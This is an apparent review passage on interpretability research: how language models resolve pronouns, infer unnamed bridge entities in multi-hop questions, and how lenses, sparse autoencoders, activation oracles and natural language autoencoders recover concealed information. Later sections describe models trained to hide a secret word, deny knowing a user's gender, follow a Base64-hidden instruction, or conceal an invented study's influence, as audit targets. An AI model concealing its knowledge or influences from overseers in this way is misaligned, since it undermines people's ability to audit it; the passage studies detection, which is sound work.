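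Applying the mixture to "it" goes beyond what Trinley and colleagues tested, since their models chose among "he", "she" and "they" and never had to identify a drug. Some behavioural evidence suggests that similar influences affect how models process other anaphors. Zhang, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models*, used texts from psychology experiments in which a general phrase refers back to something specific, as when "the metal furniture" means a chair that a mechanic kicked. They measured surprisal, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to a word. People usually read words with higher surprisal more slowly.

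In one experiment, the antecedent appeared about 6 or 15 sentences before the anaphor, and the text's title either focused on it or didn't. In four of the five models, surprisal was lowest when the antecedent was both near and in focus, and highest when it was neither. A competing antecedent of the same kind, such as a desk that the mechanic walked past, slows human readers, but no model's surprisal fully matched the human pattern for these competitors.

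If the same holds for "it", warfarin should be easier to recover when the conversation is plainly about warfarin and harder after many messages on other subjects. But surprisal measures only how expected the anaphor is, so Zhang and colleagues used comprehension questions to check which referent the model had chosen. In the experiment with titles, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 24B answered nearly all of these questions correctly regardless of distance, so a model can still identify a referent that has become less expected.

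## Inferring an entity that is described but never named

Suppose a user asks, "Which vitamin reverses the anticoagulant named after a Wisconsin research foundation?" The drug is warfarin, which the conversation never names, and the answer is vitamin K. The model needs two facts from its weights, one leading from the description to the drug and one from the drug to the vitamin:

$$e_1 \xrightarrow{\;r_1\;} e_2 \xrightarrow{\;r_2\;} e_3$$

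Here $e_1$ is the foundation, $e_2$ is warfarin (the bridge entity) and $e_3$ is vitamin K. The relation $r_1$ is "anticoagulant named after" and $r_2$ is "vitamin that reverses". Researchers call this a two-hop question. In most of the experiments below, the model must answer without first writing out its reasoning.

The earlier question about ibuprofen would be a poor test of this ability. Ibuprofen is risky with anticoagulants in general, so a model could answer "no" from the word "anticoagulant" alone.

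### Three explanations of a right answer

A model that answers "vitamin K" may have inferred the bridge entity, "warfarin", and used it to reach the answer. It may instead have recalled the answer directly, because its training data often mentioned the Wisconsin foundation and vitamin K together. A third possibility is that "warfarin" can be decoded from the model's activations, but the model doesn't use it and answers from the direct association. The following tests help distinguish these cases.

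| Test | Bridge computed and used | Answer recalled directly | Bridge readable but idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for the bridge with a probe or lens | Present | May be absent | Present |
| Replace the bridge with another entity | Answer changes to match | No change | No change |
| Leave the first relation out of the question | Answer becomes unlikely | Answer stays likely | Answer stays likely |
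| Use facts whose two ends never met in training | Model can still answer | Model fails | Model fails |

Two studies apply the last test. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, leave out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the answer, the United States, from her name. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, instead train models on invented facts, so no earlier text can have linked the subject to the answer.

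### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They trained a replacement model that imitates the original's feed-forward layers with 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. For this prompt, they graphed which features influenced which others and grouped features with related meanings.

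In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Together, the Texas features and the features for naming a capital promote "Austin". The graph also contains a path to "Austin" that bypasses Texas, so two of the explanations in the table apply to the same answer.

A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the group for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened that group but left the Texas features largely intact. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

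The swap is the strongest evidence, because a model that relied only on a link from Dallas to Austin would have kept its answer. But this evidence comes from one prompt, chosen because the method worked on it. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The method also takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how attention heads bring the relevant information together.

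### Replacing a spider with an ant

Anthropic researchers later tried such swaps on many questions in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They used a refinement of the logit lens, which they call the Jacobian lens. It first translates a middle layer's vector into the format of the last layer, using a matrix $J_\ell$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] \qquad\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

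The derivative measures how a small change to the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final vector at the same or a later position $t'$. The researchers averaged it over a thousand texts. $W_U$ converts the result into a score for each word in the vocabulary. The lens therefore shows which words a vector tends to make the model output, at that position or later.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the vector's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else unchanged. For example, components of 5 and 1 would become 1 and 5. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

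On 50 two-hop questions, swapping the bridge for a randomly chosen replacement of the same kind produced the matching answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The bridge swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by a median of about 17 percent, so the model seems to use the bridge before it has the answer. If the direction for "ant" already contained some "6", the two swaps should take effect at the same depth. The failures are less informative because the model may have recalled the answer directly, or the direction may capture the concept poorly.

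The researchers also built ordinary probes for the bridges and split each into two parts. One part combined up to 25 Jacobian-lens directions and accounted for 10–15% of the probe's variance. Swapping along this part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. Most of what such a probe detects therefore doesn't drive the answer. The paper compares the lens directions to a "global workspace", a theory of conscious access in people, but the result doesn't depend on that comparison. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes intermediate results simply as nodes in a causal graph of concepts.

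In a further experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish that never named its language. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whatever the task, but swapping it for "French" affected only some tasks. After the swap, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The results were similar across eight passages. The model must represent the language in some form to continue the text in Spanish, but it doesn't get that information from the representation that the lens reads.

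### The heads that find a country

Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, studied bridges in puzzles that don't state the relations. The model has to continue "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," with "Ottawa", the capital of Oshawa's country. The bridge is Canada. Other puzzles start from universities or landmarks, or have a country's telephone code as the answer. The puzzles cover more than 40 countries, and Gemma-2-27B, an open-weight Google model, solves them with high accuracy when given 20 examples.

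Hong and colleagues patched attention heads at the last token from one kind of puzzle into another. The source puzzle might require the telephone code of a university's country and end with EPFL, a Swiss university, while the target puzzle might require the capital of a city's country and end with Birmingham. Patching a head that carries the answer should push the model towards a telephone code, whereas patching one that carries the country should make the model answer "Bern", which is correct for neither puzzle.

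Patching two neighbouring heads in layer 24 together had by far the strongest effect. In patches from university-and-code puzzles to city-and-capital puzzles, the capital of the source puzzle's country became the top answer more than 40% of the time and entered the top ten at least 73% of the time. Without the patch, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. These heads also produced similar outputs for puzzles involving the same country, regardless of the starting clue or the type of answer required. Other heads, mostly in deeper layers, responded to whether the answer should be a capital or a code.

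This is good evidence that the model uses a country that the prompt doesn't name. It is weaker evidence that the two heads infer the country, as Hong and colleagues describe, because the heads may only be copying a country that earlier layers had already computed at "Oshawa". Patching only at the last token can't distinguish between these two explanations.

The number of examples changed how much the heads mattered. With only two examples, the heads' outputs already differed noticeably by country, but patching them had little effect on the answer. The smaller Gemma-2-2B had a weaker, noisier version of the mechanism and was much less accurate. The researchers also found signs of the mechanism in puzzles about products and founders, where the bridge is a company rather than a country.

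### One bridge after another

Questions that chain more relations together require a model to infer more unnamed entities. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on an invented world of 500 people, in which each person outside the top level has 20 relations to others. The training text stated every individual fact, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and included some questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?". The test questions used combinations that the model had not seen.

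In a model trained on four-step questions, linear probes could consistently identify all the intermediate people only at the last token before the answer. The name comes almost at the end of these questions, so earlier tokens could not contain any information about the people it leads to. Yao and colleagues then replaced the last token's vector with one from a question that differed in one intermediate person. Changing the first person had the most effect in layer 1, and changing the second had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3. The third person and the fourth, who is the answer, mattered in still deeper layers. The model seems to look up each person from the one before, a few layers at a time.

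The models needed far more training questions for each extra step. The table gives the smallest number tested that brought accuracy above 80%.

| Steps in the question | Training on these questions only | Training on shorter questions first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | – |
| 3 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |

The last column excludes the shorter questions. Mixing these in from the start helped much less than teaching them first. Four-step questions need more training questions mainly because relations can be combined in $20^4 = 160{,}000$ ways, compared with $20^2 = 400$ for two steps. When every four-step question used the same first two relations, the original 20,000 questions were enough.

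Yao and colleagues also proved that the number of layers $L$ must in the worst case grow in proportion to the number of steps $k$:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits per value, $d$ the width of the vectors and $H$ the number of heads per layer. The proof assumes that attention doesn't depend on whom the question is about. Earlier sections described how a model can save layers by combining changes in pairs. That is hard here because a combined relation such as "teacher of the instructor" has to give the right result for everyone it might apply to, which can take more information than the available vectors can hold. The bound is very loose. With 16-bit values, the smallest GPT-2 has $8pdH \approx 1.2$ million, so for four steps the formula requires far less than one layer. The bound shows how the required number of layers grows, but it can't explain why the trained models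 used as many layers as they did.

### When the answer becomes readable first

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, question whether models trained on ordinary text follow this orderly sequence. They tested two open models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, on questions about real facts that take two to four steps to answer. They took a vector from the question, put it in place of a word in a separate prompt that asks the model to describe something, and checked which entities the model then mentioned. This method needs no trained probe. The table gives the average earliest layer at which an entity became readable, for questions the model answered correctly.

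| Model | Steps | First bridge, at the subject | First bridge, at the last token | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| | 3 | 3.6 | 9.9 | 5.1 |
| | 4 | 5.4 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| | 3 | 4.1 | 17.8 | 4.6 |
| | 4 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 4.2 |

On four-step questions, Llama's answer became readable at an earlier layer than the first bridge, the unnamed entity that the first step leads to. The answer was read at the last token, and the bridge at the subject, the entity where the chain starts. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. It could not happen if the model worked strictly step by step, because the model would need the bridge to find the answer. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including some from the end of the chain, and that attention in deeper layers then selects the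 answer.

The averages support the inversion in fewer cases than the paper's title suggests. The answer comes before the first bridge at the subject only in Llama's four-step questions. At the last token alone, the answer comes first in five of the six rows, but the model may have computed the bridge at the subject and used it from there. Liu and colleagues find no inversion in two-step questions, such as the one about warfarin.

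An answer that is readable early may also contribute little to the model's final prediction. The researchers disturbed activations at different positions and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, disturbing the last few tokens in early layers reduced it more than disturbing the subject did, and the effect grew with the number of steps. In Llama, where the inversion was clearest, disturbing those tokens had much less effect than disturbing the subject. The early answer could partly be a guess from the wording, since a question about an official language makes some languages likely answers before the model has identified the country.

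When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out any steps, the Jacobian lens showed 21, 42 and 49 becoming more prominent together in the middle layers. They reached the top of the lens's ranking in the expected order, and patching confirmed that the model used them at those depths. So results can become partly readable in parallel even when the model finishes the steps in sequence.

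### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Liu and colleagues' counts also show how often models fail to combine facts they can recall individually. When Llama 3 8B could answer each step separately, it answered 59% of the two-step questions and 41% of both the three-step and four-step ones. For GPT-J-6B, the figures were 44%, 27% and 19%.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this failure in an eight-layer model trained from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own but used only 95% of them in two-step examples, which allowed four kinds of test question. The looped model in the last column runs the same four layers twice.

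| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary training | Looped training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also seen in two-step examples | Also seen in two-step examples | Perfect | 100% |
| Seen only on its own | Also seen in two-step examples | Partial success, late in training | 97% |
| Also seen in two-step examples | Seen only on its own | Near chance | 97% |
| Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | Near chance | 84% |

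The pattern depends mostly on the second fact. These questions give the first entity, then the first relation, then the second relation. The bridge was readable with the logit lens at the first relation by layer 5. Zhang and colleagues replaced the vector there with one for the same bridge from a different fact. The model answered correctly after this replacement more often as training went on, and its accuracy on the first two kinds of question rose at about the same time. The lower layers had learned to represent an entity the same way regardless of which fact led to it.

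The upper layers cause the failure on the other two kinds. Suppose the model learns "vitamin K reverses warfarin" only as a separate fact. When the question names warfarin, the lower layers can find vitamin K, and the upper layers only have to turn that result into an output. In the two-step question, the lower layers have to find warfarin first, which leaves the second step to the upper layers. They never learned this fact, so the model can fail even when the bridge is correct and readable. This account fits the finding that a linear formula could predict the final vector from layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-step questions.

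Looping helps because the same layers handle both the words and the intermediate result. It helped less on sentences about real facts. A looped Llama-style model scored 74% and 62% on the two hardest kinds of question.

Balesni and colleagues' findings with larger models fit this account. After fine-tuning on invented facts, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Ordinary training text mentions real facts in many ways, so the upper layers may learn to use them.

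Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found that even success can be misleading. They trained small models only on single facts and then asked two-step questions. The models failed until the researchers added a trivial exercise, repeating the name of each bridge entity. The exercise also worked for a model too simple to take two steps:

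$$f(X) = \Big(\sum_t E_{x_t}\Big) W_{\text{proj}}$$

This model adds up one vector $E_{x_t}$ for each word and converts the sum into scores for the possible answers. Each word contributes separately, so the model never identifies the unnamed entity from one part of the question and then applies the rest to it. It succeeds because training links the subject directly to the final answer. Its accuracy fell as each subject took part in more chains, and ordinary transformers showed much the same decline.

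The researchers looked for such links in larger models by fine-tuning them on single facts, then using prompts that left out the first relation, such as "the novel was born in the city of", which doesn't mention the author. For questions the models had learned to answer, the author's birthplace still became much more probable. For questions they still failed, it became only slightly more probable. This shows that a direct association often accompanies a right answer, but a model could have the association and also compute the author. Swapping the author inside the model, as with Texas and California, would show how much each contributes.

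### Facts in the weights and facts in the context

A model can fetch a pronoun's referent only if the word is in the context, as the failed pointer to "cod" showed. To infer an entity from a description, the model must have learned the right facts in training, in a form it can combine.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on questions that join unrelated facts, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Always guessing the most likely answer would score below 5%. Using facts learned in training and no written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and GPT-4, an older model, scored 9.7% and 3.9%. All the models were at or near chance on four-step questions. The Gemini scores could be too high, because Google doesn't let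 users turn off the model's reasoning and the workaround may have missed some of it.

Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on these questions. But when Greenblatt supplied tables listing every fact and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered all the two-step and three-step questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-step ones. With tables, each step only requires matching a word to an entry, so the difficulty lies more in recalling each fact from the weights in time for the next step than in following the chain.

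Filler, a count from 1 to 300 before the answer, raised the Gemini and Opus 4 scores. Without it, Gemini scored 46% on two steps and 18% on three. Filler adds positions at which the model can compute but doesn't add layers. The large gap between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro suggests that newer models may do better.

### A description followed by a pronoun

A conversation can require both processes. Suppose the user writes, "My grandmother takes the anticoagulant named after a Wisconsin research foundation," and then asks, "Which vitamin reverses it?" None of these studies tests such a pair of messages, so we can only infer how a model handles them.

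The model might identify warfarin at "foundation", where the description becomes complete, and store it there. Attention heads could then fetch the drug when the model processes "it", but only in layers above the one where warfarin first appears. If that happened at layer 30 of 80, the model would have at most 50 layers left to fetch the drug and recall the vitamin. Alternatively, the model might identify the drug only at "it", after attention heads look back to the description. Feng and Steinhardt's experiments similarly don't show whether the model worked out "Bangkok" while reading about Thailand or after the question about Bob's city.

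The Jacobian-lens experiments give some reason to expect the later route. When researchers asked about a passage's tense before showing it, the lens detected "past" as the model read the passage. When they asked only for the next word, the lens did not detect "past", although the model still used the right tense. In a chat, the question usually comes after the description, so the model may not need to represent "warfarin" in a form the lens can detect during the first message.

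Patching could test this. Researchers could write a second conversation that describes heparin only as the anticoagulant named after the Greek word for liver, then ask "What reverses it?" in both conversations. For heparin, the answer is protamine. They would replace the vector at the end of the first conversation's description with the matching vector from the heparin conversation, one layer at a time. If the answer changed to "protamine" only for patches at or after the layer where the drug's name becomes readable, the model probably identified the drug before it reached the pronoun.

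## Detecting a word that a model knows but does not say

In the experiments with bridge entities, the model could name the bridge if asked. For example, it could have answered "warfarin" if a user had asked which anticoagulant is named after a Wisconsin research foundation. Researchers have also trained models to use a particular word without ever saying it. The word is then in neither the prompt nor the reply, so any direct trace of it must be inside the model. Because the researchers chose the word, they can measure how often a method recovers it.

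### Learning a word from hints

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 "Taboo" models, named after the party game in which players describe a word without saying it. Each is a copy of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned on conversations about one secret word, such as "moon" or "smile". In these conversations, the assistant gives hints, and the user guesses wrongly or asks for another hint. Another model wrote the conversations, and the researchers checked that the secret word never appeared in them.

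A model can still learn the word, because training rewards it for predicting the hints. Suppose one hint mentions borrowed light, another the tides, and another a face that changes through the month. No hint names the moon, but all of them are more probable if the text is about the moon. Gemma had already learned a great deal about the moon, so a small change to its weights that makes "moon" the topic improves its predictions of every hint. After this training, the models could invent new hints for the right word, but none of the 20 models gave the word when the researchers asked for it in ten straightforward ways.

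### What layer 32 reveals

Cywiński and colleagues asked each model for a hint and applied the logit lens to layer 32 of 42 while it replied. In the model whose unstated word was "smile", the probability of "smile" peaked at around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it. Such peaks often occurred at "a", "the" or a quotation mark, where a noun could come next. To guess the unstated word, the researchers averaged each word's probability over the reply, discarded the words the model had written and chose the remaining word with the highest average.

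They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite an activation $h$ as a combination of a few directions from a very large set:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a fixed vector, $d_i$ is a learned direction, called a feature, and $f_i(h)$ is the strength of that feature in the activation. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero, so many features correspond to a recognisable concept. To use invented numbers, an activation in the "moon" model might be 6 times a feature for the moon plus 3 times a feature for riddles, with all other strengths at zero. The autoencoder in this study had about 16,000 features, and the researchers selected those with the highest average strength over the reply.

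| Method | Models whose word it found in at least one of ten attempts (%) | Attempts that found the word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0 | 0 |
| Logit lens, top guess | 35 | 16.5 |
| Logit lens, top five guesses | 75 | 35 |
| Sparse autoencoder, top feature | 35 | 12 |
| Sparse autoencoder, top five features | 55 | 35 |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95 | 54.5 |

The last row shows that these words can be guessed from good hints alone, without the activations. The internal methods show that the word itself becomes readable inside the model as it writes a hint. The autoencoder's scores also depended on the researchers having already matched features to the 20 secret words by hand. A success means that a feature they had linked to the right word was among the strongest. Someone who didn't know the words would have to work out what each feature means.

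### Three kinds of secret

A follow-up by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, added two other secrets. In one group, each model learned to answer as if every user were a woman, or as if every user were a man, while denying that it knew the user's gender. Another model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, followed an extra instruction, such as to reply in Polish, that appeared in the prompt only in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. The model must get the word and the gender from its weights because neither is in the context, whereas the instruction is in the context in encoded form.

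A small language model then tried to guess each secret from one prompt and its reply, with or without the output of an internal method. Some prompts were ordinary requests, such as asking a Taboo model for a hint. Others were demands for the secret, which the model usually refused.

| Information for the guessing model | Word, ordinary | Word, demand | Instruction, ordinary | Instruction, demand | Gender, ordinary | Gender, demand |
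|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 42.1 | 1.1 | 23.7 | 13.4 | 51.8 | 50.5 |
| Plus logit lens | 84.0 | 4.1 | 18.5 | 21.4 | 68.2 | 66.2 |
| Plus words most similar to the activation | 85.1 | 2.8 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 55.7 | 57.9 |
| Plus descriptions of autoencoder features | 62.4 | 1.4 | 19.9 | 26.3 | 85.4 | 87.0 |
| Plus words most similar to those features | 84.7 | 2.9 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 57.6 | 60.7 |
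| Best method from outside the model | – | 7.2 | – | 96.8 | – | 97.7 |

The figures for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses, while those for the instruction are ratings of how close the best of five guesses came. When the prompts were demands for the secret, the best method for all three kinds of secret used only the model's inputs and outputs.

To choose among the autoencoder's features, the researchers multiplied a feature's average strength by a term that favours rare ones:

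$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log \frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is the average strength and $d_f$ is the share of all text on which the feature is active. With natural logarithms, a feature with strength 2 that is active on one token in a thousand scores 13.8. A feature with strength 10 that is active on half of all tokens scores only 6.9.

The internal methods doubled the success rate at finding the word when the model was giving a hint, but achieved almost nothing when it was refusing. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without using the word, so its activations may contain no trace of the word at that moment. Similarly, the Jacobian lens could read a passage's tense only when the task called for it. If a method finds no trace of a word, the model may still know the word but not be using it.

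The doubling seems real, because the same methods applied to the original Gemma misled the guessing model and lowered its score. But a Taboo model's training can exaggerate such results. In an earlier draft of this study, the training data contained only conversations related to the secret, which biased the activations towards the word and made the internal methods unrealistically effective. The researchers then added ten times as much unrelated chat. The 20 original Taboo models were trained without this addition, so their scores may be inflated too.

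Even with the added chat, the same word matters in every game a Taboo model plays, whereas in an ordinary conversation a model has to recover a different referent for each question. Of the three secrets, the encoded instruction is the closest to ordinary conversation, because the model has to decode it from the prompt. The logit lens helped little with that secret, and it lowered the score on ordinary prompts.

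### Activation oracles

The lens and the autoencoder produce lists of words or features that somebody has to interpret. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs from copies of the model under study. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?", and a placeholder token for each activation. After an early layer, the researchers add the activation $v$ to the oracle's own vector $h$ at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

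$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

If $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $v = (0, 2)$, the result is $(3, 9)$.

The oracles trained on about a million examples, none of them about secret words. In most examples, the oracle had to predict the text just before or after the place an activation came from. In the rest, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text or questions about a model's instructions. The training activations all came from the original models, but the oracles could also read activations from models that had since learned a secret. On prompts that demanded the Taboo word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

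The oracle did noticeably better at finding the Taboo word when it was given only the vector at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, rather than the vectors from the whole prompt. This change raised the score of an oracle trained on a narrower set of questions from 4.4% to 21.6%. The model works out the first word of its reply at that marker, so the secret word is plausibly active there. For the hidden instruction and the user's gender, the vectors from the whole prompt worked better.

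Like a powerful probe, an oracle may also infer something that the model under study has not. Anthropic, several of whose researchers worked on the method, gives the example of a model that represents various details about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle could draw that conclusion itself and report it as the model's, just as it could infer "warfarin" from "anticoagulant" and "Wisconsin".

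### Paraphrasing the text

The simplest form of this problem is text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the words around an activation and answers from those. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two older methods of describing activations on questions such as what a country's currency is. The better method, a forerunner of the oracles, answered 64% correctly from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and Llama itself answered 64% correctly from the text alone. With Ministral 8B, the scores were 61% from activations and 68% from the text alone. High scores on such questions therefore don't show that a method extracts anything beyond the text of the prompt.

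Li and colleagues then taught the model under study some facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods, that the describing model had never seen. When the names and foods were also made up, both methods scored zero. In another test, they took real foods that fitted each person's apparent nationality and shuffled them among the people. The descriptions matched the original pairings better than the shuffled ones the model had learned, so the describing model was evidently guessing from the names.

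In a reversed experiment, only the describing model knew the facts, so a faithful description should never have contained them. The oracles' predecessor still stated the facts 12% to 45% of the time. Some of that could be chance, because each question had at most ten possible answers.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled facts on their newer oracles. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a model without the training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores are low, given that the open models could answer more than 80% of such questions when asked in the usual way. But the prompt gave only a name, so the oracles must have read some of the facts from the activations.

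The Taboo result is harder to attribute to text inversion, because the prompt asking for the secret word is the same whichever word the model is hiding. An oracle that only reconstructed the prompt could not tell the "moon" model from the "smile" model.

The evidence outside Taboo is less favourable. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested the released oracles for Qwen3 on three tasks whose answers could not be obtained from the surrounding text. The oracles scored at or near chance on all three. In one task, the oracle had to predict the answer to a sum before the model had written any of the answer, and it produced the same few numbers whatever the sum was. Activations can hold such numbers, since the Jacobian lens had revealed intermediate results in Claude Opus 4.5, but the smaller Qwen3 models may not compute them as early.

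The oracles did better at explaining why a model had changed course in its reasoning, but after editing the text, the researchers concluded that the correct answers mostly repeated nearby keywords. When asked about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracles answered mainly from their own knowledge. They did detect real signals in tasks closer to their training, such as when researchers had altered the activations but the text did not yet show the change.

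Readers also can't tell when an oracle is guessing, because its answer is plain text with no sign of certainty, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out. The paper cites tests in which about half the answers were too generic to check. Better training may help. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tried new question data and activations from several layers at once, but predicts that the largest gains will come from replacing the task of predicting nearby text.

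### Rebuilding the activation from a description

An oracle needs training questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder does not, because it checks each description against the activation itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one for several of Anthropic's Claude models from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for the share of variation they recover:

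$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation and $\bar{h}$ the average one. If the average squared error is 0.3 with the description and 1.0 without it, the score is 0.7. The trained autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one of their examples, the prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and gave its first line, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Before Claude Opus 4.6 had started the second line, the description of its activation at the end of the first already mentioned "rabbit". This alone is weak evidence, because anyone who sees "carrot" and "grab it" might guess the same rhyme. The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, rebuilt an activation from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's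 own activation. The model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time.

This edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, although the edit mentioned no number. So the description had captured something the model was using. The set-up was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

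The descriptions also contain many false details, such as quotations from texts that the model never saw. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and that statements recurring at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. This makes it harder to identify an unstated referent, because a description might correctly indicate that a conversation is about blood thinners but give the wrong drug.

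*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers to 12 Taboo models, made by training four base models to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". The verbalizers' descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions, although none of the three words appeared in the prompts. Each verbalizer was trained only on the original model, so its training could not have revealed which word the Taboo model was concealing. Text inversion could still contribute where the model's reply contained a hint.

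An auditing experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doesn't have this safeguard. A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had learned about an invented Oxford study and was concealing that the study shaped its behaviour. The verbalizer's descriptions sometimes named the study even when the prompt was unrelated, but the verbalizer started as a copy of that model and so had information about the study in its own weights. The finding is useful to an investigator, who only needs to learn the secret, but it doesn't establish that the activation contained it.

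*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared the two approaches on the same activations. Monitors were somewhat better at picking out the true account of an activation when they read an autoencoder's description than when they read an oracle's answer to a general request. A more specific question might improve the oracle's answer, but it would also make the answer easier to guess from the question's wording.

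### Separating reading from guessing

A stricter test would keep the text fixed and vary only the fact the model is taught. Researchers could train 20 copies of a model, teaching each that a different drug is named after the same invented institution, the Halden Foundation. They would then ask every copy, "Can my grandmother take ibuprofen with the drug named after the Halden Foundation?" An oracle trained on none of these facts would receive one activation at a time and have to name the drug. If it only reconstructed the question or relied on its own training, it would have no basis for giving different answers for different copies. Giving the same answer every time would be right for one copy in 20, or 5%.

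Swapping activations between copies provides a further check:

$$\text{reading gain} = \text{accuracy with a copy's own activation} - \text{accuracy with another copy's}$$

If the oracle named a copy's drug 45% of the time from that copy's activation and 2% of the time from another copy's, the gain would be 43 points. An oracle that ignored the activation would have a gain of zero. Existing proposals include parts of this test. Li and colleagues suggest asking questions that the two models would answer differently, to see whether the activations change the describing model's answer. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends also running every test without activations. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) swaps the activation while keeping the list of possible answers the same.

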